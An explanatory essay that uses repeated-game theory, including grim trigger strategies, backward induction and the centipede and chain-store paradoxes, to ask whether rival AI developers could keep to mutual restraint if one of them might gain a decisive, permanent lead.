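# Cooperation between AI developers when a decisive final stage may lie ahead

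## Why does cooperation between rivals need a future?

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes situations in which two rivals would both gain from holding back, but each would gain more by pushing ahead while the other holds back. Such rivals can often keep an agreement that no court will enforce, as long as they expect to deal with each other again, because a rival who cheats loses the other's future cooperation. Once both know that a meeting is their last, neither has any future cooperation to lose by cheating.

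The companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may be rivals of this kind. A slower, more careful pace could be safer for all of them, but each has reason to fear slowing down alone. Their case differs from that of other rivals because one of them might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all the others and keep that position. AI development would then have a final stage, after which the losers could no longer reward or punish the winner. People disagree about whether such a stage is coming, and nobody can say when it would arrive. To see why it would matter, we can start with a single meeting between two developers and then add the prospect of later ones.

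### One meeting

The usual model of cooperation between rivals is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither confessed. In the AI version, two developers choose between racing, which means going as fast as possible, and restraint, which means keeping to a slower, safer pace. A developer that chooses restraint might train new models more slowly, test them for longer before release, or put staff and computing power into safety work that it shares with its competitor.

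*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses almost the same pair of choices. The players are two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, without knowing the other's choice. In the model, accelerating takes resources away from reducing risks.

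Suppose that two developers, A and B, value the four possible outcomes as follows, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers have no unit. They stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, national security, its own exposure to an accident, and any concern it has for the rival. Including that concern matters because a player whose numbers counted only money could rationally cooperate out of concern for the other's income, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics.

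If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by showing restraint too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

Joint racing is the only equilibrium of this game. An equilibrium (often called a "Nash equilibrium") is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If both developers were racing and A alone stopped, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing while the other held back.

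Talking beforehand doesn't change this, because each developer could promise restraint and still do better by breaking the promise. A court could change it by enforcing the promises. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) observed that players can reach outcomes such as joint restraint by contract where somebody enforces contracts, but hardly at all where nobody does. Two companies in the same country have a court above them, at least in principle, but the United States and China do not.

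How well these payoffs fit AI is debatable. Abraham and colleagues list what the first country to arrive might gain, including influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and a military edge. They also describe a feedback loop in which each side's acceleration pressures the other, so even people who would rather be careful feel they have to hurry. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes the payoffs, arguing that if the chance of catastrophe is high enough, racing against a restrained rival stops being attractive and joint restraint also becomes an equilibrium. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and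 0 fit only if the chance is lower than that, or if the developers believe it is.

### Many meetings

Now suppose the two developers play the same game repeatedly, perhaps once for each new generation of models, and each sees what the other did before choosing again. Game theorists call a single round the stage game.

Repetition lets each side respond if the other cheats. Aumann compared it to an enforcement mechanism and gave the example of a businessman who cheats his customers, makes a quick profit and soon loses his business. In a 1956 passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, the economist Thomas Schelling, who shared the prize with Aumann, wrote that many agreements hold only because both sides see that cheating would destroy later agreements worth more than the immediate gain. He thought that parties with no future together could even create something like one by dividing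 a single large bargain into consecutive parts.

The simplest strategy that uses this idea is grim trigger, in which a developer holds back until the other races once, and then races forever. If both developers adopt it, neither ever races, and the threat of punishment sustains their restraint without being carried out.

Whether cooperation holds depends on how much the developers care about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ (delta), which is a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. Magazinnik's *Repeated Games* lists impatience, inflation, death and the chance that the game ends among the reasons for discounting.

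A payoff of x in every round, forever, is worth y = x + δx + δ²x + … today. The terms after the first are the same series starting one round later, so they add up to δy. This gives y = x + δy, and therefore y = x/(1 − δ).

Suppose that B follows grim trigger and A is thinking about racing.

- If A keeps to restraint, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ).
- If A races now, it gets 5 once. From the next round on B races for ever, A's best reply is to race as well, and A gets 1 each time. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

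By racing, A gains 2 today and gives up 2 in every later round. Restraint pays at least as well if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these payoffs to show that restraint can last only if the players value the next round's payoff at least half as much as this round's. If that weight, δ, is 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 to A and a breach only 14. If δ is 0.3, a breach is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3.

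The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for the temptation of racing against a restrained rival (5 here), R for the reward of joint restraint (3), P for the punishment of joint racing (1) and S for what a restrained developer gets against a racer (0). Restraint requires R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiply both sides by 1 − δ, collect the terms with δ, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

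The condition for cooperation does not include S, the payoff to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Rasmusen (1992) explains in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that a player who departs alone from joint cooperation never receives that payoff. This is a little surprising for AI, where a common argument for racing is the fear of being the one who slowed down while the other side didn't. That fear is relevant to whether to trust a rival in the first place, but not to whether to cheat a rival who is keeping the agreement.

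The threshold rises steeply with the temptation payoff, T. When Jackson and colleagues raise T from 5 to 10, the threshold climbs from 1/2 to 7/9, and at 100 it would be 97/99, which hardly any real developer could meet. The threshold can also be low. In Magazinnik's trade example, a country gets 12 for protecting its industry alone, 10 under free trade and 4 in a trade war, so a discount factor of 1/4 is enough. Cooperation gets harder when joint racing is almost as good as joint restraint, because the punishment is then mild. With P at 2.5 in the developers' game, the threshold would be 0.8. For AI, the temptation payoff is the main concern, because the prize for getting ahead may grow from one generation of models to the next, while the formula assumes the same payoffs in every round.

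### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Equilibrium alone is a weak test, because a set of strategies can be an equilibrium even if it depends on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has already cheated.

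Aumann gives an example of a threat that fails. Rowena can either give herself and Colin 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can then cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel forever after Rowena's first greedy choice, and in theory this deters her if the discount factor is at least 0.9. But if she is greedy anyway, carrying out the threat means that Colin gives up 1 a year forever and gains nothing. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley solved this problem by having Colin punish Rowena only until her greed has stopped being profitable, and having her punish him if he fails to do so.

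The developers' threat is more credible because the punishment is racing, which is each developer's best choice against a rival that races. But its credibility also depends on how grim trigger is worded. Magazinnik shows that the usual version, in which a player reacts only to the other side's breach, is subgame-perfect only if δ is exactly at the threshold. Suppose A races once. Because B has not breached, the rule tells A to return to restraint in the next round, just as B begins its punishment. B can punish A and collect 5 once and then 1 for ever, or forgive A and collect 3 for ever. B prefers to forgive whenever δ is above one half, and A can foresee this, so the threat does not deter A. Jackson and colleagues avoid the problem by having both players defect for ever once either has deviated. Both developers then race in every round and neither gains by stopping alone, so the threat is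 credible for any δ of one half or more.

Permanent punishment is also harsh, because one misread signal about a rival's training run would end cooperation for good, and both sides would then have good reason to renegotiate. Milder punishments avoid this but require more patience. If both developers race for two rounds after a breach and then return to restraint, the developer that breaches gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. Restraint then needs δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.62. One round of punishment would not deter anyone who discounts the future at all, because the loss of 2 comes a round later than the gain of 2.

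### What repetition permits

In the 1950s several game theorists suspected that results like these held well beyond the prisoner's dilemma, and the eventual theorem is called the folk theorem because it began as this folklore. If the players are patient enough and the game has no last round, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more on average than the worst the others could force on it. A developer in the example can always secure 1 by racing, so permanent restraint can be an equilibrium, as can restraint in two rounds out of three or an unequal deal that leaves both sides above 1. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved that with two players the result also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium, once δ is close enough to 1. But the theorem shows only that cooperation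 is possible and gives no reason to predict it, since permanent joint racing is also an equilibrium however patient the developers are. Rasmusen showed that perfect equilibrium rules out virtually no sequence of moves over a finite stretch of such a game, and concluded that anyone who favours one equilibrium needs a further argument for it.

The theory is more useful as a guide to when cooperation will be difficult. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names several obstacles, including a large number of players and delay in observing what others do. To show the effect of numbers, it uses identical firms that keep their common price high, each ready to drop its price to cost if anyone undercuts. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market for one round instead of its share, so the threshold for δ with n firms is 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two firms and four fifths for five. Delay also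 raises the threshold. If A could race for two rounds before B noticed, it would collect 5 twice, and the δ required for restraint would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71. There are more than two leading AI developers, and they can hide much of what they do.

Patience, numbers and delay all change the size of the threshold, but the derivation also assumes that a next round is always possible. The term 2δ/(1 − δ), which holds A back, adds up the losses in every later round, without end. The developers need not expect the game to go on for ever, since a steady chance that it stops only lowers δ. But the argument fails if both sides know that a particular round is the last. In that round the future loss is zero, so A compares only 5 with 3. Cooperation then fails in the earlier rounds too, by backward induction, which means reasoning step by step from the end of the game. A decisive advantage would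 give AI development a last round of this kind, because the loser could not reduce the winner's payoff by racing afterwards.

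## Why does a known last round undo cooperation from the start?

Suppose that developers A and B know they will play exactly five rounds, with the same payoffs as before, and that each sees what the other did before choosing again. For simplicity, suppose also that each cares only about its total payoff over the five rounds, so δ is 1. Neither developer is impatient, so impatience can't be why cooperation fails here.

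Nothing follows round 5, so it works like a single meeting, in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. So both race in round 5, regardless of what happened earlier.

In round 4, each developer can work out that both will race in round 5 and get 1 each, whatever they do now. Adding that 1 to every payoff gives the totals for the last two rounds:

| | B shows restraint in round 4 | B races in round 4 |
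|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint in round 4** | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| **A races in round 4** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Every payoff has gone up by the same amount, so racing is still better whatever the other does (6 beats 4, and 2 beats 1), and both race in round 4 as well. They add 2 to each payoff in round 3, 3 in round 2 and 4 in round 1. The added amount never depends on what they do now, so it never gives them a reason to hold back. They race in all five rounds and finish with 5 each, although restraint throughout would have given them 15 each. In a game of a hundred rounds, they would still race every time and get 100 each instead of 300.

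The effect on grim trigger, the strategy that kept the peace in the endless game, shows the unraveling one step at a time. Suppose that each developer holds back until a date it has privately chosen, or until the other races, and then races for the rest of the game. These are A's totals:

| Round in which B plans to start racing | A's total if it starts in the same round | A's total if it starts one round earlier |
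|---|---|---|
| Never | 15 (A never races) | 17 (A races in round 5) |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | no earlier round |

A developer always gains 2 by starting to race one round before its rival, so each has a reason to keep moving its start earlier until both race from round 1.

### Farmers, chain stores and centipedes

This reasoning is older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a passage in which David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second won't help the first, because he knows that his neighbour, once helped, would have no reason to return the favour. Both lose their harvests. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the argument for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, but doubted that sensible people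 would follow it.

Selten made the doubt harder to ignore in 1978 with a story about a chain store. The chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. When one enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives the payoffs for each town:

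| What happens in a town | Competitor | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The competitor enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it shares the market, which earns it 2, rather than starting a price war, which earns it 0. The competitor foresees this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore be wasted, since the twentieth competitor will enter anyway. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain earns 40. Yet if it fought in the first five towns and the other 15 competitors then stayed away, it would earn 75. Selten thought such deterrence was plausible, and he called the result a paradox because the formal analysis did not support his view, as Trockel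 (1986) explains. A known last round undermines the credibility of the chain's threat to fight in the same way that it undermines the credibility of the developers' promise to cooperate.

Rosenthal's paper also introduced what became known as the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can stop the game on their turn. Sugden (1991) gives a version with three moves. If A stops at once, nobody gets anything. If he continues, he pays £1 and B receives £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A receives £10. Finally, A can stop, or pay £1 so that B receives another £10, and the game ends either way.

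| How the game ends | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the first move | 0 | 0 |
| B stops at the second move | −1 | 10 |
| A stops at the third move | 9 | 9 |
| A continues at the third move | 8 | 19 |

At the third move A would stop, since 9 is better than 8. B, expecting that, would stop at the second move and take 10 rather than 9. A, expecting that, stops at the first move and takes 0 rather than −1. They leave with nothing, though they could have had 9 each. (A diagram of a game with a hundred such moves has a hundred legs, hence the name.)

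### Could an empty threat save cooperation?

Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out. A weaker equilibrium concept that admits such threats might allow some restraint, and in the chain-store game it does. Suppose the chain plans a price war against anyone who enters, and every competitor stays out. A competitor that entered would get 0 instead of 1, and the chain already earns 100 without having to fight. Nobody gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the chain would not want to carry out its threat.

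Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that no equilibrium can contain a last round in which somebody cooperates with positive probability. Suppose there were such a round in a five-round prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, say round 3, and that A might show restraint in it. Both developers then race in rounds 4 and 5, and A gets 1 in each. If A raced in round 3 instead, it would gain 2 in that round if B held back, or 1 if B raced. It could still race in rounds 4 and 5 and get at least 1 in each, however B responded. A is better off changing its plan, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one. The same argument excludes every other round, and also plans that use a coin toss to decide whether to race.

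The two games differ in how severely a player can be punished. A developer that races gets at least 1 in every round, and it gets exactly 1 when both race, so its rival can't threaten it with anything worse than mutual racing. The chain store can threaten a price war, which would leave an entrant worse off than if it had stayed out.

Subgame perfection still makes a difference to the developers' plans, but only for situations that never arise. A developer might plan to race in every round, but to hold back if it had itself already shown restraint twice. Since it never shows restraint, this exception doesn't affect its payoff, and the plan can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In all these equilibria, the two developers race in all five rounds.

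### What the argument assumes

The result depends on five premises, and a failure of any one of them can make room for restraint.

1. There is a last round. In an endless game the reasoning has no place to start.
2. The date of the last round is common knowledge, meaning that both developers know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A commonly known limit that the game cannot pass would also do, since the developers could reason back from the limit.
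3. The last round has only one equilibrium. If it had a good one and a bad one, the developers could agree to play the good one only if both had behaved well until then.
4. The payoffs are the ones in the table, in every round and after every history.
5. Rationality is common knowledge. Each developer chooses what is best for itself, each knows that the other does, and so on without end.

Milchtaich and Weiss study what happens when the premise about payoffs fails. In one of their models, players who have cooperated for a while come to care about each other, so cheating becomes less attractive as the game goes on. With the developers' numbers, A would hold back against a restrained rival in round 5 if it gave B's payoff at least two thirds as much weight as its own, because 3 + (2/3 × 3) equals the 5 it could get by racing. That is a lot of goodwill between competitors, and it has to build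 up quickly enough. If racing is still the better choice in some middle round, restraint fails in that round and then in the earlier ones, so the goodwill never forms.

The premise about rationality is demanding because it includes what each developer knows about the other. To race in round 5, a developer only needs to understand its own payoffs. To conclude that it should race in round 4, A must also know that B is rational and will race in round 5 whatever A does. In round 3, A must know that B will race in round 4, so it must know that B knows that A is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, and round 1 requires four. Doubt at any layer can be enough to stop the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if A is certain that B is rational, A might cooperate because it suspects that B believes A doubts B's rationality.

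### What should a player believe after a move that reason forbids?

From the late 1980s, several critics argued that the premise about rationality is implausible or even incoherent. They included the philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden, who wrote *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989). Sugden later made the objection using the three-move centipede game. Rabinowicz (2000) reviews the debate in *Backward induction in games*.

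A is right to stop at the first move only if stopping is better for him than continuing, which depends on what B would do if he continued. But B has also followed the proof, and she knows that a rational A stops at once. If he continues, he has done something the proof ruled out. She might conclude that A is irrational, that A thinks she is irrational, or that A thinks she takes him to be irrational. The premises describe only rational players, so she cannot use them to work out which is true.

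Let p be the probability B assigns to A irrationally continuing at the third move. If B continues, she expects 9(1 − p) + 19p, or 9 + 10p, compared with 10 for stopping, so she continues whenever p is above 0.1. If A expects her to reason this way, he should continue at the first move and collect 9 rather than 0. The proof that he stops can hold only if p is at most 0.1, and Sugden saw no reason why it should be. He concluded that for some games we cannot assume common knowledge of rationality.

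The five-round game has the same difficulty. Even after both developers have held back for three rounds, the backward argument implies that A should expect B to race in round 4. Some critics went further and called the premises self-defeating. A could hold back on purpose, so that B doubts A's rationality and finds it worthwhile to cooperate for a while. The premises would then imply both that A should race and that A would do better by not racing.

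Aumann defended the argument in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, play follows the path that backward induction predicts. He assumed what he called substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose rationally at every one of his possible moves, even those he knows the game will never reach.

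The economist Ken Binmore accepted that Aumann's conclusion follows from its premises, but argued in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that the premises leave out what matters. A rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if he left it, and leaving it would be evidence of irrationality, which the other players would be foolish to ignore. Aumann had insisted that his theorem did not cover what players would do off the path. Binmore replied that, if so, it cannot show that staying on the path is rational either. He preferred a different equilibrium of the three-move centipede, in which A stops at once but B would continue with a certain probability if given the move. With Sugden's payoffs that probability is one tenth, which makes A's expected return from continuing 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as he gets by stopping.

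Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, answered with a proof that needs no assumption about moves the players never reach. It assumes common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at every move they do reach. If the third move were the last one reached, B would have known at the second that A was about to stop, so continuing would have been irrational because she would have given up 10 to get 9. If the second move were the last, A would have known at the first that continuing would get him −1 rather than 0. So the game ends at the first move, and B never has to interpret an impossible choice. Aumann noted that this weaker assumption is not enough in every game. Broome and Rabinowicz (1999), in *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, also judged the backward argument valid for the centipede.

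Aumann's 1995 theorem doesn't directly cover the developers, because they choose at the same time in each round, but his later reasoning still applies. If restraint could occur when rationality is common knowledge, there would be a last round in which it could. A developer showing restraint in that round would know that both would race in every later round. It would also know that racing now would give it a higher payoff, since the rival couldn't push its payoff below 1 a round afterwards. Showing restraint would therefore be irrational, so common knowledge of rationality rules out restraint in every round.

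This doesn't fully answer Binmore, because it shows only that restraint and common knowledge of rationality can't occur together. A developer deciding whether to hold back in round 1 wants to know how its rival would react, which the proof doesn't show. Much of the disagreement is about this question. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, apparently contradicting Aumann. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, built a model in which both results hold, and traced the difference to how each man understood the phrase "if the player were to reach this move". Binmore himself argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" has a suitable meaning.

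Aumann's common knowledge is absolute certainty that no surprise can overturn, which is probably too strong an assumption for real rivals. Ben-Porath (1992), in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games*, instead studied players who initially assign a probability of one to each other's rationality but may change their minds after an unexpected move. Backward induction is then no longer the only possible result. A developer's belief in its competitor's rationality is surely closer to Ben-Porath's version, and even weaker.

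### How much of the argument is left?

The conclusion about the final round still holds, because a developer in round 5 does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. The result about Nash equilibria also holds, since it follows from the payoffs alone. But in an equilibrium, developers already predict each other correctly, and they may have no way to arrive at those predictions.

The prediction that sensible rivals would race from round 1 is much weaker. Rosenthal never believed the equivalent prediction for his own game. He used to ask people to imagine a sensible stranger choosing between two outcomes. In one, neither of them would get anything. In the other, the person asked would get a million dollars and the stranger would get one dollar. He then asked how much guaranteed money they would want instead of letting the stranger choose. Most would take less than a million, even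 though the stranger only had to prefer a dollar to nothing. Rosenthal concluded that when a lot is at stake, people don't completely rely on others to be rational.

He then showed how quickly such doubts can grow. In a longer centipede game, he supposed that a player picks the better of two moves with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the amount the player gains by doing so, up to a maximum of 1. At the final move, stopping gains 1, so the player stops with a probability of 0.9. That small chance of a mistake makes continuing more attractive one move earlier, where stopping gains only 0.7 and the probability of stopping falls to 0.78. The effect grows with each step back, and the players are certain to continue well before the reasoning reaches the first move.

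In the developers' game, doubt about whether B will race gives A a reason to hold back only if A thinks B might hold back in return. If B sometimes held back only by accident, A would gain more by racing.

Small stakes can have a similar effect to doubt. In a hundred-round game, a developer that races only in the last round against a rival using grim trigger gets 302 instead of 300. If neither developer cares about differences of that size, both can hold back until the last few rounds and neither will want to change its plan. The economist Roy Radner developed this idea, known as epsilon equilibrium. It does not guarantee cooperation, since joint racing from the start remains an equilibrium. The argument for cooperation is also weaker if the last round carries a prize far larger than the others.

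The backward argument is therefore most convincing close to the end, where it depends on few assumptions about what each side believes. If two developers agreed that only two more generations of models remained before one of them won for good, A would only have to expect B to race in the last generation, whatever A did now, to give up on restraint, and would not need four layers of knowledge.

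## Would AI development have a last round?

The five-round game ended because its rules said so. AI development has no such rule, and companies and governments will still be dealing with one another after any given model appears. One stage of it works as a last round only if nobody can make a developer pay afterwards for what it did. That takes three conditions:

1. The losers lose the power to punish. They can't hurt the winner by racing, by sabotage or by war.
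2. The winner needs nothing further from them, such as chips, trade or political support, that they could withhold.
3. The losers can't see a breach and answer it before the winner's lead is out of reach.

Punishment and dependence are matters of degree. In the earlier grim trigger calculation, a breach raised A's payoff by 2 at once and lowered it by 2 in every later round. Suppose that A's lead weakens B, so that B can lower A's payoff by only L per round, whether by attacking A or by refusing to trade. Restraint now requires δL/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 2/(2 + L). When L is 2, the threshold is one half, as before. It rises to 0.8 when L is 0.5 and to about 0.95 when L is 0.1. When L is zero, no amount of patience is enough. So a lead can end cooperation without being completely decisive, if the others can then do little to hurt the leader.

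### Why a lead might be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Duration matters because a defeated rival that recovers after ten years can punish the winner, and a patient winner would take that into account beforehand.

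*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning before criticising it. According to this reasoning, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would automate most labour. Large groups of AI systems working together would speed up economic growth and technological progress, and the resulting lead would turn into military superiority. Many people also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, the better systems this produces speed it up further, and whoever starts the process first gains a growing lead over everyone else.

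Nuclear weapons are the most obvious way for a loser to punish a winner, so any argument that AI development would have a last round has to account for them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, for example through cyberattacks that completely disable the other side's means of retaliation. On this view, the leading superpower could then neutralise any adversary quickly and with little damage to itself. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give a decisive advantage even against nuclear deterrents.

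Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that none of this needs a sudden leap in technology. For example, if AI makes research ten times faster and one developer has this AI six months before anyone else, then in those six months it makes as much progress as it would once have made in five years. Its lead on the calendar is still six months, but the gap in technology is now ten times as wide.

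*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) points out that other problems requiring cooperation between rivals often get easier with time. An overfished sea yields less each year, so the reward for cheating shrinks. The damage is also visible to everyone, and the same fishing nations deal with each other repeatedly. An AI lead, by contrast, may grow with use, and rivals can't easily observe it. The essay adds that the most pessimistic models of the race have no repeated rounds, because whoever finishes first locks in its position and the loser has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike.

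Abraham and colleagues put a last round into the repeated version of their model for RAND because they treat AGI as a one-time event. Two countries choose their pace in every round, AGI may arrive in any round, and the game ends once one country has it. But the loser is not destroyed, and even gets a positive payoff from using AGI after the technology spreads. The game ends only because the model contains no later rounds, so the winner's and loser's payoffs must account for everything the countries might do to each other afterwards. If the loser could still retaliate, the winner's payoff would have to be lower. The model therefore shows what would follow if AGI ended the game, but gives no independent reason to believe that it would.

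### Could the losers still hit back?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring full domination. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to imagine a level that lets whoever reaches it dominate everyone one level below. It may be more plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a developer would have to stay ahead for many levels while its rivals did everything they could to catch up.

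Rivals can catch up in several ways. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to reach it. A follower can also train its own model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation, or steal the leading model. AI companies generally stand at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that the companies could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.

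Even a country with much better AI might not be able to turn it into military power quickly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe judged such a quick conversion unlikely, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. Military strength depends heavily on how many drones and other weapons a country has, and robotics, which could speed up their manufacture, has progressed slowly.

A follower's weaker AI may also be good enough to do harm. The research group Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. This ability would not come close to deterring a superpower, but it suggests that a developer some months behind the leader would still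 have the means to retaliate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. AI might find ever more efficient ways of training AI, so that returns stop diminishing, and it might help the leader secure its systems against theft. Their estimate of the stakes changes only modestly. They first give a country that races alone a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for joint restraint, and then lower the 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is less certain than advocates of racing think. They ask readers to consider only the order of these numbers, but that order determines whether cooperation is possible in the final round. Restraint can be an equilibrium even in a game played only once if racing alone is worth no more than joint restraint, and backward induction then has no certain defection to start from. If racing alone is worth even slightly more, cooperation fails in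 the final round as before.

### What would the winner still need?

If the winner would still need the losers, it has a reason to keep its promises to them before it wins and to treat them well afterwards. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines from the Netherlands, so no country can currently build leading AI alone. But the United States depends mostly on its allies, which does little to protect China, its main rival. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and only about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China is also more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply, as Stewart (2026) notes in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, although trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled to it through Malaysia. Taiwan and the Netherlands could punish the United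 States for breaking an agreement with China, but they would need their own reason to do so.

A leader might also want political support. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that democracies would gain "robust military superiority" through AI. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the other half of his plan was to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their backing, so the winner would still be bargaining with others. The leader could come to need other countries less, though, if AI and robots eventually supplied everything it now buys from abroad.

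Unlike a country, a company that outruns its competitors still has a government above it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a group of AI forecasters, the US President uses emergency powers to sell most of the leading company's computing power to a competitor. To reach a true last round, a company would have to escape its government's control or have that government on its side.

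### Do leads last?

The arguments for racing depend on the assumption that "temporary speed advantages translate into permanent strategic positions", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts it. Among the leading American developers, advantages in 2026 were brief. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. In January, OpenAI's best model scored 50, Anthropic's 49 and Google's 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic took first place in February, and then Google took it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

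The lead changed even faster in the autumn. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index on October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points. Google overtook it the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Within three weeks Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. Google's next model, released on November 18, scored 61 and came third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newest model (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The leader also depended on the ranking, and on November 22 Google held the first three places in the testing platform Arena's ranking of text models, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews.

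These changes show that being first with a model doesn't yet prevent others from competing. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the argument for a decisive advantage concerns AI that can do most AI research by itself, and no developer's lead has yet come from such AI. The index also covers only models that developers let outsiders test, and it measures how well they perform tasks rather than how much power they give their owners.

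The gap between the leaders and everyone else is less reassuring. On the new version of the index, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best model overall, up from 3 points before, though part of the change may come from the new choice of tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model performed about as well as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A follower half a year behind is still close to the leader now, but if research became ten times faster for the leader first, the same lag could amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

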